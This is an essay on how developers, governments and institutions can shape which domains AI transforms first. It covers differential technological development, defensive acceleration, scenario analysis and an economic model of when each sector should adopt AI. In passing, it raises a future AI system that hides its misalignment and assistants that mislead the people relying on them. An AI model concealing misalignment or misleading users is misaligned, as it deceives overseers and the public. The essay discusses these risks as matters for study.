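# Choosing which domains AI transforms first: how far developers, governments and institutions can set the order

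## What it means to choose which domains AI transforms first

Artificial intelligence (AI) is changing software, science, medicine, schooling, warfare and AI research, but not all at once. Choosing which domains AI transforms first means making decisions that bring forward or delay the change in one *domain*, an area of activity such as coding or medicine, relative to others. A *transformation* is a change in how a domain works that is large enough to alter who does what, at what cost and with what power.

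AI adoption can differ widely between domains, as coding and schooling show. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that AI wrote more than 80% of the new production code in its own codebase (Ghosh, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, 2026). In September 2026 New York City, the largest school district in the United States, announced a one-year "pause" on student use of AI through eighth grade. The pause covers about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the city's students (Gould, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, 2026).

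A model that can write production code can also, more or less, explain fractions to a ten-year-old, so most of this gap comes from decisions about who may use the models and for what. Taitt notes in *No AI until high school* that even the New York decision still lets teachers use approved tools to plan lessons and translate materials.

### Ability, availability and change

Saying that AI "has transformed" a domain could mean any of three things, which can happen years apart. *Ability* comes when a model can do the work. *Availability* comes when someone offers the model for that work and the law allows people to use it. *Change* comes when institutions reorganise around AI by hiring different people, buying different equipment, and adding and dropping steps. New York's pause did not affect ability, but it removed availability for one group of users.

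Even in coding, there is a gap between AI being available and the domain changing. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million records of code changes, task tickets and calendar entries from 718 firms. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different dates, so the two economists could compare firms that had adopted them with firms that had not yet done so. Coding productivity rose with both assistants, which help a programmer, and agents, which carry out tasks themselves, but output and employment did not change in proportion. With agents, the problem was code review, the step where engineers check each other's changes. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code. All the data came from one engineering-analytics platform, whose customers may not be typical firms. Still, if AI produces code faster than people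 can review it, similar backlogs seem likely in domains that require more checking and have slower checkers.

Anthropic's own figures offer some support for this. Three months after the 80% figure, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The two figures measure different things, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. But a model can evidently write most of a company's code well before it leads most of the company's research.

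Which domain comes first depends on the stage being compared, such as when AI becomes able to do the work or when the work actually changes. Suppose models learn to read medical scans before they learn to draft contracts, but hospitals need a regulator's approval to use them and law firms do not. Legal work could then change before medical work, even though AI was able to read scans first. A decision can change the order at one stage without changing it at the other.

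### The levers and who holds them

AI transforms some domains before others even if nobody tries to choose the order. In *Preparing for Launch*, an essay for the US think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Burga and Hwang expect AI to succeed first in fields where people can easily turn knowledge into the chunks of text or symbols that models process, check solutions quickly, and put new capabilities to use without delay. Much of programming meets all three conditions, but particle physics does not, because accelerators produce its data slowly and expensively.

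A *lever* is a decision that can move one domain earlier or later than this default. The table groups the main levers by the stage they affect most directly.

| Lever | Stage | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ability | AI developers; agencies, universities and firms that own records |
| Evaluations | Ability, sometimes availability | AI developers, research institutes, regulators, large buyers |
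| Computing power | Ability and availability | Chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers, governments |
| Release and access | Availability | AI developers |
| Public money and procurement | All three | Legislatures, funding agencies, public buyers such as health services and armed forces |
| Licensing and liability | Availability and change | Legislatures, regulators, courts, professional bodies, school systems |
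| Complementary equipment or institutions | Change | Employers, universities, hospitals, public agencies, philanthropies |

A model learns from its training data. A developer can add or remove data from a given domain, and the owners of closed records can open them. Fist and colleagues point to scientific datasets that sit on hard drives in government agencies and universities.

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do. A good test in one domain gives developers a target in that domain, and a regulator or buyer can demand a passing score before anyone uses the model.

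Computing power means the chips that train and run models. A developer divides its chips among projects, while a government can subsidise chips at home or use export controls to keep them from a rival.

Release and access covers who a developer lets use a model, when, and on what terms. One version is *differential access*, which gives some users a capability before others. For example, a developer might give a model that finds security holes to people who defend computer networks some months before releasing it to the public.

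Public money and procurement include grants, prizes, subsidies and purchase contracts. A health service that commits to buying a certain kind of diagnostic tool gives the tool's makers a market they would otherwise have to find.

Licensing and liability rules determine who may use AI for which work, and who pays when it does harm. New York's pause is also a rule of this kind, although a school system imposed it rather than a legislature.

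Complementary equipment and institutions are whatever a domain needs besides the model. Drug discovery needs laboratories to test the molecules a model proposes, and software development needs reviewers to check the code it writes.

Nobody holds all seven. A laboratory can decide to train a model on biology, but it cannot license the resulting medicines, and a medicines regulator cannot make a laboratory work on biology. So when someone writes that "we" should put medicine before AI research, it helps to ask who "we" refers to.

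### Differential technological development and defensive acceleration

The idea of choosing the order in which technologies develop is older than today's AI, and so is the worry about who "we" are. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. He thought people could still affect how fast various technologies develop and potentially their sequence, though "to what extent depends on how we define 'we'". His proposed policy, *differential technological development*, was "to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could acquire the weapons.

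The word "implementation" in Bostrom's original definition places the choice at availability and change, after somebody has invented the technology. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) sets this definition beside Bostrom's 2019 restatement, which uses "development" in both halves and so moves the choice back towards ability. Later writers mostly use "differential technological development" for both, which is one reason discussions of it can get muddled.

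Bostrom's version took up only a few paragraphs, and the idea got its first full academic treatment in *Differential technology development* by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022). They define it as affecting the relative timing of innovations to reduce a specific risk across a portfolio of technologies. Their model example is low-emission energy, which governments pushed ahead because of the harm from fossil fuels. They would delay or halt technologies that increase risk and advance three kinds that reduce it. Sandberg, one of the five co-authors, explains these three in a separate chapter, also titled *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, as carbon capture does to a coal plant. A defensive technology leaves the risky one largely unchanged and protects people from it, as seat belts do. A substitute gives the same benefit with less danger,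 as solar power does.

The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation. The revised abstract makes a slightly weaker claim, offering "one lens" for generating options that people should then weigh more broadly. When Sandbrink and colleagues announced the preprint online, they listed the names they had rejected, including "responsible innovation sequencing", which describes the idea fairly well.

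*Defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The name is a response to "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a movement that wants faster technological progress in general. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) sympathises with much of e/acc but holds that "not just magnitude but also direction matters". The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin credits the core idea, promoting technologies that favour defence and discouraging those that favour attack, to differential technology development, and cites the 2022 paper. d/acc adds a condition about power. Buterin distrusts plans that give a small group extreme, opaque control in the hope that it behaves well, and so prefers vaccines, air filtering, secure software and cryptography, which protect people without a central authority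 to run them. Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), combines the two tests by favouring technology that defends over technology that harms, and technology that disperses power over technology that concentrates it.

Choosing which domains AI transforms first overlaps with both ideas but is not the same as either. Bostrom and Sandbrink's group compare separate technologies, usually with AI as one of several, whereas this choice concerns the order in which a single general-purpose technology changes many domains. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, comes closer with "differential application development", which means speeding up the beneficial uses of AI without trying to shape the underlying technology.

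The standard for a good order is also wider than that of differential technological development, which ranks technologies by risk. Fist and colleagues object that ranking by risk leaves out the benefits of progress, such as vaccines against malaria and tuberculosis. A government might want AI in medicine early simply because people are ill now.

### Order is not speed

Much of the public argument about AI concerns how fast it should go, which is a separate question from which domains it should transform first. Suppose that, if nobody intervenes, AI will transform AI research in 2 years and pandemic defence in 5 (the numbers are invented). Halving the speed of everything changes the dates to 4 and 10 years, so AI research still comes first, and the wait between the two grows from 3 years to 6. Delaying both by 2 years gives 4 and 7 years and leaves the wait unchanged. In general, if the two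 dates are $T_1 < T_2$, multiplying both by the same positive number or adding the same delay to both never reverses their order.

A lever on the order of transformation shifts one domain's date more than another's. Suppose AI is due to transform AI research in 2 years and pandemic defence in 5. A programme that brings defence forward by 4 years reverses the order. A programme half as strong brings defence forward by 2 years, which keeps the order but cuts the wait between the two from 3 years to 1. If the danger lies in that wait, the weaker programme still provides most of the benefit. "Changing the order" should therefore include changing the gaps, and Sandbrink and colleagues' phrase "relative timing" covers both.

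A measure designed to slow AI overall could also change which domains it transforms first. Buterin's 2025 essay also proposes a "soft pause" built into hardware, which could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025). This would probably cause the most delay in domains that still need better models. It would have less effect where adequate models already exist and are waiting for a licence, because licensing doesn't depend on AI chips.

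Conversely, speeding up one application may speed up AI as a whole. Forethought considers this a small worry for applications peripheral to AI progress, such as automated negotiation tools, which might attract some investment to AI but might also draw talented people away from core AI work. It is a larger worry for automated research, where methods that work in one field can spill over into others.

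### Two questions for the evidence

Showing that an effort changed the order requires estimating its *counterfactual acceleration*, meaning how much earlier something arrived than it would have without the effort, and then showing that other domains did not speed up just as much. This is harder than showing that a funder paid for something and that it then appeared. Forethought warns that a deliberate investment may only displace work that the market would have paid for, or work that better AI will soon make trivially cheap. The three stages add another difficulty, because an intervention that raises ability in a domain may change little if progress there is held up by a bottleneck like code review in software.

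It is unclear whether anyone would know which order is better. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom lists superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting", arguing that its dangers will have to be faced at some point anyway and that it could help with other dangers, including those from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as risk-reducing, and suggests that opinion may follow whichever danger people are discussing at the time. He also reports that some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, while others call them "obviously" offensive with equal confidence.

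Sandberg is more hopeful about prediction when the risk follows from a technology's defining features, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Sandberg counts general-purpose technologies among the hard cases because their effects are unpredictable and mix good with bad. AI is among the most general of these, but a single use of it may be easier to judge. Most people would agree, for example, that better screening of orders for synthetic DNA makes a pandemic less likely, whatever they think of AI in general.

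## Strategic arguments that the order matters and can be changed

When AI transforms a domain, it creates new tools, new fortunes and new ways of making decisions, which affect how people handle the next transformation. Suppose AI makes arms-control inspections cheap before it makes a new kind of weapon cheap. Governments then have inspectors ready when the weapon arrives. If the weapon comes first, they face it without inspectors and may soon trust each other too little to let any in. That order leads to a much worse decade, even though the same two technologies arrive either way.

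That is a reason to care about the order. But acting on it only makes sense if the order isn't already settled, somebody can tell a better order from a worse one, and the available interventions can change the timing enough to matter. Few critics deny that early changes affect later ones, and most of the dispute is about whether these conditions hold.

### Cyborg periods

One way to describe AI's progress in a domain is by who does the work best. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the *cyborg period*, a term some writers on AI strategy have used since 2023, people working with AI outperform both unaided people and AI alone. In the AI period, human help adds nothing or makes the result worse. Chess and Go have gone through all three periods. Some domains may never reach an AI period, and others may skip the cyborg period almost entirely.

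Cyborg periods matter because people in them are more powerful than before and still in charge. A team that uses AI to improve its negotiation or safety research can prepare for what comes next. Once AI outperforms everyone in a domain, it may be too late to change course there. So it would help to automate coordination between people before automating AI research, or to automate alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) before research that makes AI more capable. Automating persuasion early looks less attractive. A newly powerful ideology might lead governments to nationalise the leading laboratories, or convince people that handing power to AI is virtuous, before anybody had good tools for judging such ideas.

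These periods describe ability, so they can mislead about the other stages. For example, a hospital may keep doctors in charge of a task for years after their help stops improving the results.

### Three paths and what each implies

What someone should do now depends on which order they expect. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) illustrates this with three hypothetical paths towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can.

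On the *silent intelligence explosion* path, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very quickly. Superintelligent systems, far more able than any person, then arrive in a world much like today's, with the same institutions making decisions. Anyone who expects this path should prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps prepare a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. Most other preparation can wait, because safe superintelligent systems could handle later problems.

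In the *turbocharged economy* path, AI agents take on bigger and bigger tasks across many industries before AI research takes off. People learn by trial and error to manage agents of roughly human ability. Some people become extremely rich while many lose their jobs, and quite different groups may hold power by the time AGI arrives. Forethought proposes building legal and technical frameworks for human-level agents early and working to keep power spread among people. The boom could produce a wealthy society that understands AI well, or one in which small elites make the key decisions out of public view.

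If AI first transforms *epistemics* (how people work out what is true), it becomes part of the infrastructure through which people find information, make decisions and coordinate. People who use the right systems then understand their situation better than anyone can today, and agreements that now look hopeless might become feasible. It would make sense to draft plans that rely on such agreements, to spend less on plans built around present-day decision-making, and to study how this path could go wrong, for example if assistants mislead the many people who rely on them.

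Forethought attaches no probabilities to these paths, and real events will probably mix them. But the paths call for conflicting priorities. A slowdown plan for today's ministries makes sense if AI research takes off silently, but may be useless if AI has already changed how ministries work. Lizka, a co-author of the article who posts under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that most preparation for advanced AI could be nearly worthless if it assumes that earlier AI won't have changed the world.

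Someone could also leave the order alone and try to make an early change go well. Forethought thinks people today have an advantage here, since people in the future can't go back to work on early changes, while later changes will attract more people and a great deal of AI labour. Early changes are also easier to predict. But the earliest change is not always the best target, because small changes tend to come before big ones and some preparation for the big ones takes years.

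Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous. If that path is fairly likely but not certain, speeding up other uses of AI could put the world on a different one.

### Choosing applications to speed up

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists candidate uses of AI for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Epistemic tools, such as AI forecasters, fact-checkers and systems that help with philosophical questions, could help people see a problem coming. Coordination tools, such as automated negotiators and AI arms inspectors that check a site without leaking its secrets, could help them agree on a response. Risk-targeted tools could help them act on particular dangers by automating safety research, protecting AI models from theft or detecting new pathogens.

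Forethought proposes four methods for speeding these up:

- *Data and evaluation.* Someone who wants AI to help people avoid bad decisions could collect a dataset of known errors. Researchers could keep working notes and records of discussions, which finished papers leave out, so that later models can learn from them. Others could build benchmarks for negotiation tools.
- *Scaffolding and further training.* Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and splits its work into steps. The next model may make it obsolete, but a few months of better performance could still be valuable at a critical time.
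- *Computing power.* As AI does more of the research, progress on an application depends increasingly on how many chips its research gets. Persuading the few people who allocate them could matter a great deal.
- *Barriers outside AI.* A forecasting tool may need a better interface, a trusted brand or stronger privacy protection before a ministry will touch it.

Forethought thinks these methods may bring obviously profitable applications forward by only weeks or months, and could bring neglected ones forward by many months or even years. It doesn't expect a gain of decades for any important application. These estimates are judgements, with no experiment or historical estimate behind them. Forethought nevertheless suggests that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this now, which is a large commitment to base on judgement alone.

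### Why speeding up needs less consent

Each of these methods speeds something up. Slowing down a dangerous use would also change the order, but Forethought argues that this is harder, because a technology arrives as soon as anyone succeeds. One developer can bring the arrival date forward alone, but delaying it to a given date requires everyone who would otherwise finish sooner to wait. If three developers would finish in months 18, 19 and 20, persuading the leader to stop delays the technology by only one month.

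Slowing down also makes enemies, since many people want the technology for good reasons, whereas few object to better pandemic monitoring.

A current dispute about slowing AI shows how much depends on agreement between countries. In an essay published on November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing frontier AI but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and wants a pause in AI research first, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

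The advantage of speeding up development is greatest while a capability is being built, because that stage requires little consent from others. A small team can build a treaty-verification tool without asking anyone, but governments have to accept the tool before it can verify a treaty. The drawback is that someone who wrongly believes a tool is protective can also build it without anyone's consent.

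### Which changes can trade places

Two technologies can swap order only if the later one doesn't depend on the earlier. Allan Dafoe, who then directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the seat belt as an example in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. A seat belt doesn't require a combustion engine, so in principle people could have had belts ready when cars spread, rather than decades later. It is much harder to imagine nuclear power arriving before coal power.

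Fist and colleagues think that, for many attacks and defences that use AI, either could be developed first. They call AI especially *path-dependent*, meaning that what people build first strongly affects what they can build next. Opening a dataset or removing a bottleneck early could therefore decide whether an attack or its defence comes first. The appropriate response differs between cybersecurity and biosecurity.

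In cybersecurity, defenders can put AI to work quickly. Google's Big Sleep agent found a security hole in SQLite, a widely used open-source database, that only malicious actors knew about and might soon have exploited. Fist and colleagues think speeding up defensive tools and security infrastructure may be enough in domains like this.

Defenders look worse off in parts of biosecurity. A terrorist group needs to release only one highly transmissible virus, whereas adaptable vaccine platforms and far-ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne viruses are slow to deploy compared with how fast the worst pandemics spread. Fist and colleagues would still speed up these defences, but they would also restrict the spread of some biological tools and have DNA synthesis companies screen sequences and customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence currently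 has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

The cybersecurity strategy is difficult to apply when defenders and attackers use the same ability. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for differential access in cybersecurity, gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which a system attacks a network to find its weak points. Defenders can use the results to fix those weaknesses and attackers can use them to get in, so nobody can build a defensive version first. For such dual-use abilities, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) identifies the key question as how far defenders can deploy them before harmful uses spread. The order in much of cybersecurity therefore probably depends on who gets access and how soon they install the fixes.

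A government can also waste money by funding a project too early. Fist and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mathematically proving the security of all the software in critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive, but that better coding models could suddenly make it affordable. Until then, a government could fix its slow software procurement, which would otherwise delay the work once the models are ready.

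### An illustration with dates

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Without intervention, a dangerous ability arrives in month 18 and the defence against it in month 21, which leaves people exposed for three months. A programme that speeds up the defence by four months reverses the order, because the defence then arrives in month 17, a month before the dangerous ability.

That month is easy to lose. Suppose the programme's methods spill over and bring the danger forward by $x$ months. Suppose also that some companies stop working on the defence because the programme is doing it, which cuts the real speed-up by $d$ months. The defence comes first only if

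$$21-(4-d) < 18-x, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x+d<1.$$

With one month of spillover, the danger and the defence both arrive in month 17. With two, the danger comes first again, but the exposure lasts one month rather than three. If companies withdraw as much effort as the programme adds, then $d=4$ and the defence still arrives in month 21. If companies were going to speed up the defence by four months on their own, it would have arrived in month 17 anyway, so the programme would deserve no credit for the good order.

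Spillover is a realistic worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up offensive abilities.

The dates above also mark when each side gains a capability, and putting it to use takes longer. If defenders need five months to install the defence and attackers need one month to prepare, attacks begin in month 19 and protection in month 22. The programme then fails to put protection before attacks, which is the order that matters, but it still cuts the period of exposure from seven months to three.

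### Markets and obsolete work

Dafoe's main doubt about reordering technology resembles an economist's doubt about beating the stock market. Someone who knows the next viable step in a technology can build a great business on it. A strategist who wants to steer technology has to find two such steps that others aren't already pursuing and pick the one with better consequences.

This argument is persuasive for anything profitable, but much less so for things that are valuable and hard to sell. Fist and colleagues give the examples of AI that checks whether scientific findings replicate and research into treatments that nobody can patent. Forethought adds that a market may take a year or two to respond, which can be long enough to matter. Forethought would also focus on work that involves people or living cells, because AI is likely to automate that work more slowly.

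Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, shows how hard it is to judge what investment in AI safety achieves. People worried about AGI did much to develop it, but companies also had a commercial reason to do so, because AI assistants that ignore what users want are bad products. Dafoe suggests that without any investment in safety, the market might have developed it perhaps two years later. Two years would be plenty in the illustration above. But RLHF also made AI far more useful commercially, so the spillover may also have been large. Dafoe still considers safety research a very good bet, and would concentrate on problems that today's products don't force companies to solve, such as a future system that hides its misalignment.

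The work may also go out of date. Deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete, and a scaffold built for this year's model may be pointless next year. Forethought therefore prefers short-term speed-ups and high-quality datasets to improvements tied to one model.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from April 2026, takes this worry further. As AI does more research and development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build good epistemic tools quickly. The shortages will then be in computing power, users' trust and ways of checking whether a tool is right when the truth is hard to establish. Forethought recommends collecting things that take human time, such as records of what wise decisions look like. Its prediction weakens the case for building tools now. If a tool will be trivially easy to build in two years, building it now helps only during those two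 years, unless the early version changes what people trust afterwards.

### If AI research comes first anyway

Forethought questions the view that AI research will transform before everything else whatever anyone does, and that we should prepare only for this "silent intelligence explosion". It argues that today's systems already seem close to the kind that could power other transformations, and that technological progress rarely makes large jumps, so systems short of AGI should cause a lot of change on their own. Forethought doesn't think focusing on a silent intelligence explosion is clearly wrong, but suspects that the scenario gets too much attention because it is easy to picture.

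Events since then support part of this reply. AI now generates most of Google's new code, and New York is closing its lower grades to the technology, so an explosion could hardly arrive in a world AI hasn't touched. But AI research could still advance faster than the other domains. By Anthropic's count, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes how automated research could speed up AI while human and institutional processes stay as slow as before, and could bring offensive abilities forward faster than the safeguards against them. Hurried governments might then adopt restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable.

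This would change the best target, but the order would still matter. Automated safety research would move to the top of the list, since it has to keep up with automated capabilities research. The order of everything afterwards would depend heavily on how a few companies and governments allocated their computing power, so it could still be chosen, but only by very few people.

### Who gets the better tools

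A commenter on Lizka's forum post worried that, on the epistemics-first path, governments would probably get powerful tools for strategic insight before the public did. The commenter added that an authoritarian government could use them to plan a permanent seizure of power without misleading anyone and without the public learning that the tools existed.

One reply in the thread agreed that it matters who gets a tool first, as well as what the tool does. Another suggested that some tools can be used to counter their own misuse, and that fairly wide access to those tools would be enough. Checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than inventing one that doesn't, which gives defenders an advantage unless secrecy or misdirection keeps them from seeing the proposal.

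Forethought has acknowledged similar dangers. Coordination tools could help a small group gain and keep power, and tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion. Forethought also worries that a mediocre or slanted tool might win people's trust early and then keep recommending itself. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, also from Forethought, explores safer designs, including secure AI intermediaries to which rival groups could show sensitive information without fear of wider disclosure.

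The objection seems right about the epistemics-first path as Forethought first sketched it. Improving judgement first isn't obviously a good order if only one ministry's judgement improves. Buterin's condition that defensive technology should also disperse power would rule that version out, but the condition is hard to enforce when the best tools need the most computing power.

### Forecasts and the cost of delay

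Forecasts of technology have a poor record. Fist and colleagues recall that in 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann foresaw the potential of semiconductors for automation and the risk of climate change, but also expected widespread cheap nuclear energy. Nobody planned the order of the developments that led to today's AI models. The chips that train them descend from video game hardware, and the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, came indirectly from Google's wish to sell more search advertising.

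Speeding up the defence can help even when the dates are uncertain. In the illustration, suppose the defence's delay behind the danger is normally distributed, with a mean of three months and a standard deviation of six. The defence then has about a 31% chance of coming first, and a four-month speed-up raises this to about 57%. Even with one month of spillover, which eliminated the defence's lead when the dates were certain, the chance is 50%. The benefit is smaller but still positive when timing is harder to forecast. If the standard deviation is 24 months, the same speed-up raises the chance only from about 45% to 52%.

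Mistaking an offensive tool for a defensive one is worse, because the effort then does harm. Dafoe's second doubt concerns this mistake. A technology's consequences are hard to judge because they include all the later technologies that grow out of it. Single uses of AI, such as screening DNA orders, are easier to judge.

Fist and colleagues propose to deal with uncertainty by measuring what AI can do. Benchmarks and early use inside AI companies can reveal an ability before it becomes widely available, which gives society time to adapt, or what they call an "adaptation buffer". For instance, if tests showed signs that a new model could help make biological weapons, society could stockpile protective equipment and monitor wastewater for new pathogens.

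They also put a number on their objection that ranking technologies by risk leaves out the benefits of progress. Drawing on the global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen, they point to a set of vaccines and other medical technologies that would together save around 3.6 million lives a year, so a four-month delay to all of them would mean about 1.2 million more deaths. This is a strong argument against holding back AI in general or in medicine, but a weaker one against speeding up a defensive technology, which delays a vaccine only if it takes money, people or chips from the vaccine's developers. Weighing such benefits against possible harms in each sector is a task for economic models.

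### Competition

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now. The three write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their post ends with a job advertisement, but their evidence still deserves an answer. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and bureaucracies after more than 10,000 years apart. Barnett and colleagues accept that humanity can delay a technology, but think it cannot forgo one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

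Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that similar societies often make different choices. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. Drago also doubts that attack has to precede defence, since nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Drago admits that steering technology is hard and takes money, focus and a clear view of the problem.

Barnett and colleagues' examples are also compatible with small changes in order, because two technologies can each arrive "roughly" on schedule and still arrive in a different order than expected. They estimate that enough computing power for a model at the level of GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They present this delay of about two years as short, which it is on the scale of history, but it is six times the four-month shift in the illustration.

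Dafoe offers a more careful version of determinism in the same interview. Historians who study individual inventions closely tend to find people making choices, while those who study centuries tend to find trends that nobody chose. Dafoe thinks both are right at their own scale, and that military and economic competition connects the two. On this account, once one group gains an advantage from a new technology, others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. In Dafoe's telling, Japan's rulers gave up firearms for roughly 200 years, but could no longer do so after American steamships arrived in 1853.

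Dafoe also suspects that many claims of path dependence are overstated, because some technologies were much more practical than their rivals. Fist and colleagues disagree. If Dafoe is right, the effect of an early push will often fade as the more practical option catches up. A temporary effect can still be enough if the defence only has to be ready for a few dangerous months.

Competition works against some reorderings more than others. A country that keeps AI out of its armed forces falls behind rivals that don't, so that choice is hard to sustain, whereas one that secures its computer networks early becomes stronger and gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Defences that benefit whoever adopts them should therefore be the easiest to bring forward, while measures that protect everyone but put the adopter at a disadvantage will usually need an agreement.

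Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objects that complete determinism assumes humanity's present lack of coordination is permanent. A civilisation that coordinated better could choose which technologies to develop. So far this is more a hope than a conclusion drawn from history. It also depends partly on the order in which technologies arrive, because tools for negotiating and checking agreements would have to come before the competition they are meant to restrain.

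## Economic models of which sectors should adopt first

Strategic arguments usually compare one defence with one danger. Economists have asked more generally which sectors should be first to adopt a technology that can spread to every sector, raises growth and might turn out to be dangerous. The most direct answer comes from *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a working paper by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) that appeared in a journal in 2024. In their model, the technology improves at a steady rate whatever anyone decides, and the only choice is when each sector starts to use it.

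### The Acemoglu–Lensman model

Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. Nobody knows whether the new one is safe. There may be a *disaster* on the way, meaning that the technology turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. If the disaster comes, firms return to the old technology where they can. In some sectors they can't, and the damage there continues. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, where it may be impossible to withdraw language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. (New York's pause suggests that schools can at least try.)

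Sectors differ in two kinds of damage. The *social damage* $d$ is the yearly harm to everyone if the disaster comes and the sector can't switch back, measured as a multiple of the new technology's output. The *private damage* $p$ is the part of that harm that the sector's own firms bear. It can be much smaller than $d$. For example, a platform may profit from carrying disinformation that is disastrous for democracy.

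People learn whether the disaster is coming by waiting. If it is, it has a fixed chance of arriving each year, so each year without it is mild evidence that it isn't coming.

Now take a *planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who counts all the harm. Before any disaster, the planner switches a sector to the new technology if

$$aQ_N - Q_O > m\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{r-g_O}+\frac{(d-a)Q_N}{r-g_N}\right].$$

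The left side is the extra output the sector gets now by switching. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster: the chance that it comes now, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the present value of everything the sector would then lose. That loss includes the old output it can no longer return to and the damage beyond what the new technology produces. The symbols are:

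- $Q_O$ and $Q_N$, the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at the yearly rates $g_O$ and $g_N$;
- $a$, how well the new technology suits the sector;
- $m$, the current belief that a disaster is coming;
- $\lambda$, the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming;
- $\eta$, the probability that a sector using the new technology can't switch back;
- $r$, the rate at which people discount the future, which has to be higher than $g_N$.

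Solving for the damage at which the two sides are equal gives a threshold $L$:

$$\frac{L-a}{r-g_N}=\frac{a-e^{-q}}{m\lambda\eta}-\frac{e^{-q}}{r-g_O}.$$

Here $q$ is the logarithm of $Q_N/Q_O$, so $e^{-q}$ is the old technology's output as a share of the new one's. The planner adopts wherever $d<L$. Firms make the same calculation but count only the damage they would bear themselves, so they adopt wherever $p<L$. If $a$ and $\eta$ are the same in every sector, so is $L$, which rises over time as the believed probability of a disaster falls and the new technology's output grows relative to the old one's.

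The planner therefore works through the sectors from least to most harmful. Firms in the market start with the sectors that are least costly to themselves, so the two orders may differ.

### A worked example

Acemoglu and Lensman work through two numerical examples. In the one with slower growth, the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, the low end of a 2023 McKinsey forecast. The discount rate is 4%, $\lambda$ is 0.05, $\eta$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 1. The initial probability of a disaster is 20%. This is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, which was 10%, because lesser disasters count too. The two technologies are equally good in year 0, so $q = 0.006t$ after $t$ years. The odds of a disaster start at 1 to 4 and shrink by the factor $e^{-0.05t}$.

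| Year | Belief in a disaster ($m$) | Old output as a share of new ($e^{-q}$) | Threshold ($L$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 21 | 8.0% | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 6.7% | 0.86 | 1.56 |
| 40 | 3.3% | 0.79 | 4.10 |

In a hypothetical example, the damage $d$ is 4 in sector A, where firms bear only 1.2 of it, and 1.5 in sector B, where firms bear 1.4.

In year 21, switching would gain either sector about 11.8% of the new technology's output. Firms in A expect to lose 11.7% from a disaster, so they switch. Firms in B expect to lose 14.6%, so they wait another two years. The planner, however, expects a loss of 16% in B and 52% in A. Firms in A switch first even though the expected harm to society is more than four times the gain.

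The planner would adopt in B around year 24 and in A around year 40. Firms adopt about a year too early in B and about 19 years too early in A, so they adopt in A first, reversing the planner's order.

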